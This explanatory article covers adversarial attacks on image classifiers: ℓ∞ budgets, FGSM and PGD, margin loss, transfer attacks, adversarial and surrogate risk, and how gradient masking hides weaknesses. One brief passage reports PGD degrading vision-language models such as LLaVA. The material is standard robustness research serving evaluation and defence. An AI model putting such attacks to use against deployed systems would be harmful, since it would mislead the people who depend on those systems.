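# Adversarial risk as an objective for robustness, and how weak attacks overstate it

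## Adversarial examples, attacks and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. A network identifies the animal correctly, but after a program changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see, the same network misidentifies it.

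Researchers would like to measure how well a model resists such changes by its adversarial risk, the average loss under the worst small change to each input. Nobody can compute this risk for most models of useful size, so researchers run an attack, a program that searches for harmful changes, and count how often the model still answers correctly. A high count may mean that few adversarial examples exist near the test inputs, or that the attack missed them. Judging which is true requires a rough understanding of how classifiers and attacks work.

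### Classifiers and their loss

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. From these it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the classifier outputs the highest-scoring class. For example, if a picture of a cat produces logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for frog, the softmax gives cat about 88%, dog 12% and frog under 1%.

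The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. This is 0.13 for the cat above, and would be 2.13 if the picture had really shown a dog. To train the model, a program computes the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes showing how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Most attacks instead keep the parameters fixed, compute the slope for each pixel, and change the pixels to increase the loss.

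Studies of adversarial examples often use three collections of labelled images. MNIST has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object. ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used standard networks as baselines, and their clean accuracy was 99.3% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 and 78.0% on ImageNet.

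### The perturbation budget

An attack without limits could simply paint a dog over the cat, so every evaluation needs a rule about which changes count. The most common rule uses the maximum-change norm, written ℓ∞:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = the largest value of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| over all pixel values i

The perturbation budget ε caps this quantity. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the budget as a limit on how much each pixel can change, with no limit on how many pixels change.

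The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attack may change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. A change of 8 is about 3% of the full range, and papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write it as 0.031. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most of their experiments on ImageNet photographs to budgets of 16 or less, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

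*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation for why such small changes can affect a network. It starts with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attack moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Random noise raises the total through some values and lowers it through others, so most of its effect cancels.

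The experiments that introduced the term "adversarial example" fit this account. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise to MNIST digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with less than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

The ℓ∞ rule is a convenience, and a real attacker has no reason to follow it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call norm-based limits like this highly restrictive, but defend their use, arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. However, a model that withstands attacks within these limits may still fail under realistic conditions.

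### How an attack searches

The cheapest gradient-based attack takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y the true label and ∇ₓL the list of slopes, one for each pixel value. The attack raises a pixel value by the whole budget where that would raise the loss, and lowers it by the same amount elsewhere. For a model whose score is a weighted sum, this is the worst change the budget allows. Deep networks are not linear, however, so a slope measured at the original image may have the wrong sign once the pixel has changed by a few levels. Kurakin and colleagues saw this effect on ImageNet, where a single step with a budget of 2 roughly halved accuracy and larger budgets, up to 32, reduced it hardly any further. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the plateau must reflect the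 single step's poor use of the extra budget rather than a model that was as robust at 32 as at 2.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the slopes after each. With a random starting point, this is the form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both training and testing. It is a loop:

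1. Pick a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for each pixel value at the current point.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the allowed range back to the edge of it, and return to step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the pulling back:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

For example, if a pixel has a value of 120 and the budget is 8, the attack can move it anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the slope is positive, a step of 2 moves it to 127. If the slope is still positive, the next step would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. The other pixels are also moving, and if their movement turns this pixel's slope negative, the next step lowers it to 126. The attack succeeds if the model mislabels the final image.

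Projected gradient descent (PGD) is not guaranteed to find an adversarial example when one exists. It follows the gradient of the loss and can stop at a local maximum while an adversarial example lies elsewhere in the neighbourhood. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher maxima, though they allowed that isolated ones might exist. Their evidence comes from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, whose gradients are informative, so it does not carry over to defences that distort the gradients.

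PGD is still used, including on models other than classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) found that it lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two openly released models that answer questions about pictures.

### The margin loss

An evaluation counts errors, but the error count cannot guide an attack's search because it stays at 0 until the model errs and then jumps to 1, with no slope in between. The attack therefore needs a smooth surrogate loss. Cross-entropy can serve, but it has a weakness when the model gives the true class a probability of almost 100%, because small changes to the image then barely alter that probability. For one loss based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example.

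Working with the logits avoids most of this trouble, because they change more evenly along the way. The margin loss is the true-class logit minus the highest other logit:

J(x) = m(x)_y − max over j ≠ y of m(x)_j

where m(x)_j is the logit for class j. For the cat above it is 5 − 3 = 2. If an attack changes the picture so that cat scores 3.9 and dog 4.3, the margin is −0.4 and the model errs. A successful attack makes J negative, so the search has to go downhill:

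xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · ∇ₓJ(xₜ) )

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, use this loss and state the problem as a minimisation, but print the update with a plus sign. The update needs a minus sign to match the stated problem, because a plus sign would move the image further into its correct class.

The choice of loss can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner attacked an MNIST classifier with a loss of this type, aiming at a randomly chosen wrong class for each image. The attack found an adversarial example for every image when they computed the difference from logits, but for only 44% to 74% of images when they used probabilities, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within their valid range.

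### What the attacker knows

PGD uses the model's gradients, and computing them requires access to the model's internals. White-box access means the attacker has the model's architecture, weights and the details of any defence. If the defence uses random numbers, Athalye and colleagues assume the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. Black-box access covers everything weaker, down to seeing only the label the model returns. Some black-box attacks estimate gradients from changes in the model's output. Others use a second model instead of the target's gradients.

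In a transfer attack, the attacker finds adversarial examples on a source model that they control and tries them on the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that this works even when the attacker starts with little data and no access to the target's internals. They gathered a small set of images, had a remote classifier label them and trained a substitute model on the labels. They then used the substitute to generate more images that would be useful to have labelled, and repeated the process. Finally, they ran a white-box attack on the substitute. The remote network, hosted by the company MetaMind, misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended such attacks to support vector machines and decision trees, and showed that the source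 and target can be different types of model.

Adversarial examples transfer unreliably between models. When Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer among six MNIST models, each set of examples always fooled the model it was made for, but error rates on the other models ranged from 2% to 87%. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the target model may have different weaknesses from the source model.

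Carlini and colleagues argue that an evaluation should assume an attacker who knows the defence. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but the converse does not hold.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The figure means little without the dataset, the budget and the attack. Mądry and colleagues reported enough detail to show how much the last of these matters. They trained one CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, and then attacked it in several ways, always with a budget of 8:

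| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained on ordinary images | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| Single gradient-sign step, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

The first transfer attack lowers this network's accuracy by about one percentage point, while white-box PGD with 20 steps lowers it by more than 41. The transfer result alone would therefore make the network seem much more robust than it is. Accuracy on these test images under the worst allowed changes is at most 45.8%, and it could be lower, since the table gives only an upper bound.

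### From 2013 to early 2018

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013 and posted online four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to evade several widely used classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues independently found adversarial examples in deep image networks, also in 2013. Researchers soon proposed defences.

One of the most promising defenses was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%, and attributed this to a reduction in the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. The small gradients turned out to expose a weakness in the attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation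 is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, observed that distillation inflates the inputs to the softmax. They scaled those inputs back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images. In a longer paper that year, they raised this to 100%.

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten detection methods they examined. One of these detected 98.5% of the adversarial MNIST digits from an attack that ignored the detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, every attempt succeeded, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed for an undefended network.

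In February 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradients that an ordinary attack could not use. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

However many attacks a defence has withstood, a single successful one is enough to refute it. Uesato and colleagues asked whether defences that had withstood the commonly used attacks were free of adversarial examples or "simply robust to current attack methods".

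## Theory: from expected risk to adversarial risk

Answering that question requires a measure of robustness that does not depend on any particular attack. Uesato and colleagues start with the average loss, which researchers ordinarily use to judge a classifier, then consider the highest loss the classifier can ever incur, and settle on a compromise between the two.

### Three risks

Let D be the data distribution, the source of the inputs x and their true labels y. The expected risk is the model's average loss on what D produces:

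R_exp = E over (x, y) ∼ D of [ L(x, y) ]

Here E stands for an average. Nobody knows D exactly, but a random sample from it can be used to estimate R_exp, and the estimate varies less by chance as the sample grows. If a model mislabels 5% of 10,000 test images, its true error rate is probably within half a percentage point of 5%. The estimate is less reliable for a loss with no upper limit, such as cross-entropy, because a few very large values can dominate the average.

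A low expected risk still allows a very high loss on particular inputs. Where a single failure would be a catastrophe, the worst-case risk matters more:

R_worst = sup over (x, y) ∈ supp(D) of L(x, y)

The symbol sup means the highest value (strictly, the least upper bound), and supp(D), the support of D, is the set of everything the distribution can produce.

A random sample does not estimate this quantity. If a model fails on one input in a million, a test set of 10,000 images has a 99% chance of containing no failures. Checking every input is also infeasible, because there are about 10^7398 possible images of CIFAR-10's size. Most are meaningless static, but excluding them would require knowing which images D can produce. The search would also need the correct label for each remaining image, and a rule that supplied those labels would make training a classifier unnecessary.

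The worst-case risk can also be the same for good and bad classifiers. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, R_worst equals 1 for any model that makes even one mistake anywhere, regardless of how rare its mistakes are.

Uesato and colleagues therefore use the adversarial risk as a proxy. It averages over inputs, as the expected risk does, but takes the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of each one:

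R_adv = E over (x, y) ∼ D of [ sup over x′ ∈ N_ε(x) of L(x′, y) ]

N_ε(x) contains the points of supp(D) within distance ε of x. The average over x is easy to estimate from a test set. The search inside the brackets is still hard, but it starts from a real input with a known label and stays close to it, so an optimiser such as PGD can make progress. PGD isn't guaranteed to find the highest loss, because with a budget of 8, up to 10^3780 images surround a single CIFAR-10 picture. Researchers therefore report the surrogate adversarial risk, which is the loss an attack actually reaches. The amount by which it falls short of R_adv is called the obscurity.

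### Why the budget must be small

The formula uses the original label y for every x′ in the neighbourhood, so the search doesn't require labelling new images. This is correct only if no change within the budget alters the true label.

If the perturbation budget is large enough to change an input's true class, even a perfect classifier can have positive adversarial risk. Suppose that numbers below 0.5 belong to class A and numbers above it to class B, and that a classifier applies exactly this rule. With a budget of 0.05, the input 0.4 can rise only to 0.45, and the classifier still correctly answers A. With a budget of 0.2, it can rise to 0.6, where the classifier correctly answers B, but the formula counts an error because the original label was A.

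### The ordering of the three risks

When the budget meets this condition, the three risks stand in a fixed order:

R_exp ≤ R_adv ≤ R_worst

The left inequality holds because x belongs to its own neighbourhood, so the highest loss there is at least the loss at x. The right inequality holds because every x′ in the neighbourhood, paired with label y, is an example D can produce, so its loss cannot exceed R_worst. Adversarial risk is the average of the highest losses in these neighbourhoods, so it cannot exceed R_worst either.

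For example, suppose three test inputs have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the highest losses in their neighbourhoods are 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0. The average loss is 0.2 and the average of the highest losses is 1.0. The worst-case risk is at least 2.0, since the point with that loss is in the support.

The right inequality depends on restricting the neighbourhood to supp(D), which attacks in practice do not do. PGD limits how much each pixel can change, but it can still produce patterns that no camera would record. If a model were correct on every natural image but wrong on such patterns, its adversarial risk over all allowed changes would exceed its worst-case risk on natural images. The left inequality holds with or without this restriction.

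### The min-max form

Mądry and colleagues made the adversarial risk the quantity to minimise in training:

min over θ of E over (x, y) ∼ D of [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the change to the input and S for the set of allowed changes. The formula nests two problems. The inner maximisation is the attacker's, who looks for the most harmful change to a given input. The outer minimisation is the trainer's, who looks for parameters that keep even that loss low.

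The form is much older than the study of adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues trace it to robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that seeks decisions that work for every value an uncertain quantity might take within a set. They trace it further back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied rules that minimise the greatest possible risk.

Adversarial risk defines robustness without specifying an attack. If the loss is small for every change in S, then no attack confined to S can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. The fast gradient sign method and PGD both try to find the change in S that maximizes the loss, though the fast gradient sign method is cruder. The guarantee requires the true maximum to be small, however, and a small loss under PGD does not establish that.

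### A worked example

Goodfellow and colleagues' account of linear models implies a gap between the effects of random and worst-case changes of the same size. An example with a linear score shows how wide this gap can be. The score has 3,072 weights, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image. Each weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the perturbation budget is 8/255.

The worst change gets every direction right and lowers the score by this much:

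3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Random sign noise also moves every value by the full budget, but a coin toss decides each direction, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

Suppose the classifier outputs "cat" when the score is above zero, and a picture of a cat scores 0.5. Noise would have to shift the score by 29 standard deviations to change the output, which has a probability below 1 in 10^179. The worst change lowers the score to about −0.46, so the classifier errs. An attacker can also cause an error with only about 76% of the directions right, or with every direction right and a budget of slightly more than 4 levels out of 255.

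The ratio between the two shifts is √3,072, or about 55, and it grows with the size of the image. No realistic number of random trials would reveal the problem.

Trained networks behave similarly. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It classified 91.31% of images correctly under random noise, averaged over 100 draws per image, but 1.25% under PGD.

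### Real attackers and small budgets

The most common complaint about the objective concerns the neighbourhood. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or re-film a screen, and their viewers do not mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning.

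Pixel budgets are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet it changes many pixel values by more than the usual budgets allow.

Gilmer and colleagues showed that a defense can offer little protection outside its perturbation budget. At the time, nobody had broken the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues within its budget of 0.3. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background pixels, by any amount, and left the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

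Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, helped introduce the pixel budget in 2014. According to the paper, he and his colleagues meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that they have not carried over. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that work on small changes can still be useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks.

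The objection is right that low adversarial risk at one pixel budget is not evidence of security in general. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss high adversarial risk, because an attacker who may crop, redraw and repaint can usually make small pixel changes too. Carlini and colleagues therefore expect models that fail the restricted test to fail realistic ones. The min-max formula is also not tied to pixel budgets. S could be the set of all crops or all readable digits, and Mądry and colleagues call for better notions of similarity. But nobody has written down such a set precisely enough to search it.

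### Which label counts as correct

Researchers also disagree about what makes a change a successful attack. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use into three. Write h for the classifier's answer and c for the true label:

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The answer is wrong for the changed input |
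| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | The answer differs from the one before the change |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The answer differs from the original true label |

The formulas of Uesato et al. and Mądry et al. use the corrupted-instance definition, since they keep the label y fixed. The three definitions agree when the classifier is right on the original input and the true label does not change nearby. Otherwise, they can differ widely. A perfect classifier always has zero risk under the error-region definition but can have high risk under the other two, as in the example of the input moved from 0.4 to 0.6.

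The error can also go the other way and make a fragile classifier look robust. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that label a string of random bits "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 10 bits, and the learned rule lists those 10 and 90 irrelevant ones. Both label a typical string "no". An attacker has to switch on about 50 bits to change the learned rule's label. Making that label wrong takes only about five on average, because switching on the zeros among the 10 relevant bits changes the true label to "yes" while the learned rule's label stays "no". Their formulas give the learned rule an average robustness of 50 bits under the prediction-change definition and at most 11 under the error-region definition, which they recommend as the default.

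Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, use a stricter definition. They count a change to an input as adversarial only if the model classified the original input correctly and a reference classifier, such as a human, gives the altered input the same label as the original. They treat anything else as an ordinary error or as no error.

Suggala and colleagues use this definition to dispute the claim that robustness must reduce accuracy. The Bayes optimal classifier always picks the most probable label, and no classifier has a lower error rate. They prove that if the reference classifier is Bayes optimal, then any classifier that minimises a weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial risk is Bayes optimal too. When they drop the requirement that the true label stay the same, the proof needs an extra condition, which formalises the demand for a small budget: inputs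 within ε of a point where the most probable label changes must have zero probability. The theorem covers minimisation over all possible classifiers with full knowledge of the distribution, so it does not guarantee that a real network trained on 50,000 images can become robust without losing accuracy.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) also notes that adversarial risk has no agreed definition, and works out when several of the mathematical definitions are equivalent. It shows that enlarging the set of inputs on which a classifier errs gives the same risk as letting an adversary shift the data distribution by a bounded distance.

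For image classifiers at the usual budgets, the choice of definition matters less than in these examples. Changes of 8 levels almost never alter the true label, so the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions nearly coincide. The prediction-change definition still differs on images the model got wrong before any perturbation. It counts a stable wrong answer as robust, whereas robust accuracy counts it as an error.

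### The cost in clean accuracy

Robey and colleagues found that training on PGD examples lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 94.38% to 84.38%. Gilmer and colleagues consider such losses themselves a security problem, because an attacker can submit unaltered images and wait for a mistake. They call this the test set attack, and a defence that adds errors on unaltered images makes it easier.

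Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors here, in a subsection under his own name. He argues that an error an attacker can easily find and repeat matters more than its share of the input space would suggest, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attacks occur. In results from Robey and colleagues, the ordinary network scored 94.38% on clean images and 1.25% under PGD, while the adversarially trained one scored 84.38% and 47.07%. By a rough calculation, the second network is more accurate overall when attackers supply more than about 18% of inputs. This threshold assumes that PGD found nearly all the errors an attacker could find, and it would rise if a stronger attack lowered the 47.07%.

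Robey and colleagues propose a middle course called probabilistic robustness. They argue that a few rare changes cause most of the damage, and that worst-case training gives up too much accuracy to guard against them. An input passes their test at tolerance ρ if

P over random δ of [ h(x + δ) ≠ y ] ≤ ρ

With ρ = 0.01, the classifier must be right for at least 99% of random changes within the budget.

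The linear score shows why this is so much easier. Random sign noise has a standard deviation of 0.017, so a picture with a score of 0.04 survives about 99% of random changes. To survive all of them, it would need a score of 0.96. Robey and colleagues prove a similar result for two classes of normally distributed data: the extra error from requiring probabilistic robustness vanishes as the number of dimensions grows for any ρ above zero, but not at ρ = 0. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates this result.

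Their training method draws random changes to each image and minimises the average loss over the worst of them. On CIFAR-10 it gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Training | Clean | Correct on at least 99% of random changes | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| On PGD examples | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| For probabilistic robustness | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The method does what it aims to do, and it provides no defence against an attacker who searches.

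In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training methods across 229 models and reached a different ranking. When their CIFAR-10 networks were trained on PGD examples, 98.01% of images passed the 99% test, compared with 94.9% for training on uniform random noise and 92.56% for the method of Robey and colleagues. They conclude that adversarial training produces probabilistic robustness as a by-product.

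Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Zhang and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before any change, because they do not consider a stable wrong answer robust. Robey and colleagues count all images. Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' rates by each network's clean accuracy gives roughly 82% of all images for PGD training and 89% for noise training, which reverses the order. Under stronger noise, adversarial training does better even after this correction. At nearly four times the training budget, its classifications stayed correct under 94.85% of random changes before the correction, compared with 70.48% for noise training.

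Probabilistic robustness is therefore a reasonable goal when disturbances are random, as with a noisy sensor, but it cannot replace adversarial risk when someone chooses them. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random noise scored close to zero under every attack they tried. Their network trained with Robey and colleagues' method scored 33.45% under 20-step PGD, which could have been mistaken for partial robustness, but 0% under an attack of the type Carlini and Wagner designed.

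### An average over inputs

Adversarial risk takes the worst change to each input but averages the resulting loss over inputs. If the loss counts errors, an adversarial risk of 1% means that attacks can succeed on 1% of inputs, which could all be pictures of the same rare and important thing. Uesato and colleagues accept this limitation and treat reducing adversarial risk as a simpler problem that researchers must solve on the way to worst-case guarantees, since a model with high adversarial risk cannot have low worst-case risk.

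Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, tried to find out what the average leaves out. Their canaries are training images to which they deliberately gave wrong labels. To choose them, they used a reference network to score each training image:

score = m(x) − ε × (sum of the absolute slopes of m at x)

Here m is the true class's margin over the runner-up. This applies the worst-case calculation for the linear score to a network's slopes at one image. A low score suggests that a small change to the image could change the network's prediction to the runner-up class.

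In their main experiment on CIFAR-10, Jung and Szyller relabelled the lowest-scoring 1% of training images, about 500, with their runner-up classes. They then trained a new network on PGD examples in the usual way, and it learned the wrong label for 67.40% of the relabelled images. Running 20 steps of PGD towards the original label, with a budget of 8/255, changed the network's prediction to that label for 91.10% of the images it had learned wrongly. An ordinary attack with the same budget succeeded on 36.82% of the test images that the network had classified correctly.

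The audit's rate is likely to be higher than the ordinary attack's even if the network has no hidden weakness. The ordinary attack has to push an image away from its true class, while the audit pushes an image back to its true class, against a wrong label that conflicts with nearly everything else the network has learned. The audit also uses planted training images that were chosen because they looked weak, while the ordinary rate covers all correctly classified test images.

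A control experiment helps separate these causes. When Jung and Szyller planted randomly chosen images instead, the network still reverted on 80% to 85% of the images whose wrong labels it had learned. Choosing weak points therefore seems to explain little of the gap, and the wrong labels probably explain most of it. However, the control is small because the network learned only 3% to 13% of the random plants, roughly 15 to 67 images, and those may have been unusually weak points.

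The comparison between defences is more informative, because the planted images are wrongly labelled in every case. Jung and Szyller audited two variants of adversarial training, MART and TRADES, in the same way. The three networks had robust accuracies between 49.79% and 52.72%, but their reversal rates were 91.10% for standard adversarial training, 88.59% for MART and 64.29% for TRADES. Networks with nearly equal average robustness can apparently differ in how easily particular labels are reversed. Some of the spread may be chance, since the experiments used a single random seed and the rate for standard adversarial training varied between 76% and 91% as the share of planted images went from 1% to 5%. Because the audit also adds wrong labels to the training data, it doesn't directly estimate the worst-case risk of the network that someone would deploy.

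## Theory: an attack as a surrogate for the true adversarial risk

Uesato and colleagues treat the loss under a particular attack as a risk in its own right, which lets them reason about the gap between that risk and the adversarial risk.

### The risk an attack measures

Let A stand for an attack. It takes an input x with label y and returns a point A(x, y) somewhere in the neighbourhood N_ε(x). The surrogate adversarial risk is the average loss at the points A returns:

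R_sur(A) = E over (x, y) ∼ D of [ L(A(x, y), y) ]

The model's obscurity to the attack is the amount by which this falls short of the adversarial risk:

Obscurity(A) = R_adv − R_sur(A)

Obscurity is high when a model has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. Obscurity depends on the attack as well as the model, so the same network can have high obscurity to a one-step attack and low obscurity to PGD.

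The loss at any point in a neighbourhood cannot exceed the highest loss there. This is true for every input, so it is also true on average, and R_sur(A) ≤ R_adv for any attack A. The inequality holds however the attack searches, so even a badly tuned attack gives a valid, though loose, lower bound on the adversarial risk. If the loss counts errors, robust accuracy is 1 minus the risk, and accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst changes. The attack must stay inside the neighbourhood, so a programming error that lets it leave would invalidate the bound.

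Obscurity also cannot exceed the robust accuracy that the attack leaves, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network that keeps 1.25% accuracy under PGD has an obscurity to PGD of at most 0.0125, but the obscurity of a network that keeps 47% could be anywhere from 0 to 0.47. Running a stronger attack B raises the lower bound, since Obscurity(A) ≥ R_sur(B) − R_sur(A). Uesato and colleagues used this inequality to measure the obscurity of published defences.

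An ordinary test loss has only sampling error, which averages to zero and shrinks as the test set grows. The surrogate adversarial risk has this error too, but it also underestimates the true risk whenever the attack fails to find the worst-case perturbation, and more test images do not reduce this bias. For example, if a model has 45.8% accuracy under PGD on 10,000 images, the choice of images gives a margin of error of about one percentage point, but adversarial examples that PGD missed could lower the true adversarial accuracy by up to 45.8 points.

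### The worst result for each input

Someone who has run several attacks can combine them. Athalye and colleagues recommend keeping the most harmful result for each image and averaging those, instead of quoting the single attack with the best average. Suppose two attacks on ten images give these results:

| Attack | Images it fools | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 60% |
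| Worse result of A and B for each image | 1 to 7 | 30% |

Quoting the stronger attack would give 50%, although the two attacks have already produced adversarial examples for seven of the ten images. In symbols, let c_a(x) be 1 if the model is still right about x after attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

average over x of [ min over a of c_a(x) ] ≤ min over a of [ average over x of c_a(x) ]

because the minimum for an image is no higher than any one attack's result on it. "Run A and B and keep the worse result" is itself an attack that stays within the budget, so the 30% is still a valid upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Adding a third attack can lower the figure or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

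Carlini and colleagues give another reason for this rule. Without it, a paper can report that one defence does better under attack X and another under attack Y, which doesn't show which defence is more robust if one of the attacks is weak. They also note that the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined figure. Combining attacks helps when they fail on different inputs, so running near-copies, such as PGD with and without its random start, wastes effort.

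A randomised classifier sometimes errs by chance, and keeping the worst of many attempts would count each of these errors as a successful attack. In some of their tests on randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

### A rounded score

The linear score from the previous section shows that obscurity can be large and easy to create. Its 3,072 weights are each +0.01 or −0.01, and the worst change at a budget of 8/255 moves the score by about 0.96. Suppose the classifier labels 95 of 100 images correctly, and 60 of those have scores within 0.96 of the boundary at zero. The worst changes cause it to mislabel these 60, so the true robust accuracy is 35%.

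PGD finds all 60. The slope for each pixel value is its weight, so PGD moves every value in the harmful direction to the edge of the budget.

If the classifier rounds its score to the nearest 0.001 before comparing it with zero, the score becomes a step function of each pixel value. Its slope is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps. If PGD starts at the original image, it computes a gradient of zero and returns the image unchanged. The measured robust accuracy is therefore 95%, which gives a surrogate adversarial risk of 0.05. The true adversarial risk is 0.65, so the obscurity is 0.60.

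Rounding shifts the score by at most 0.0005, so it gives almost no protection, yet an evaluation with PGD would show an improvement of 60 percentage points. Starting PGD from a uniformly random point within the budget barely helps. The random start shifts the score by a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is enough only for images already very close to the boundary, and PGD then gets stuck at the new point.

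An attack does better if it compares scores at two separate points, as gradient-free attacks do. If it moves every pixel value up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically changes by five or six rounding steps, which is enough to identify harmful combinations of moves.

Real networks can be altered just as easily. Uesato and colleagues note that anyone can make a model non-differentiable by replacing its softmax with a hard maximum, which outputs 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest. Every label stays the same, so every adversarial example remains. The hard maximum also hides more from an attacker than the rounding does, because the outputs at two points differ only if their labels differ.

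Since R_sur(A) = R_adv − Obscurity(A), a defence can improve its reported score by lowering the adversarial risk or raising the obscurity. A researcher who tries many designs and keeps the one with the best score selects for both, even without intending to raise the obscurity.

### Predicting obscurity before an attack

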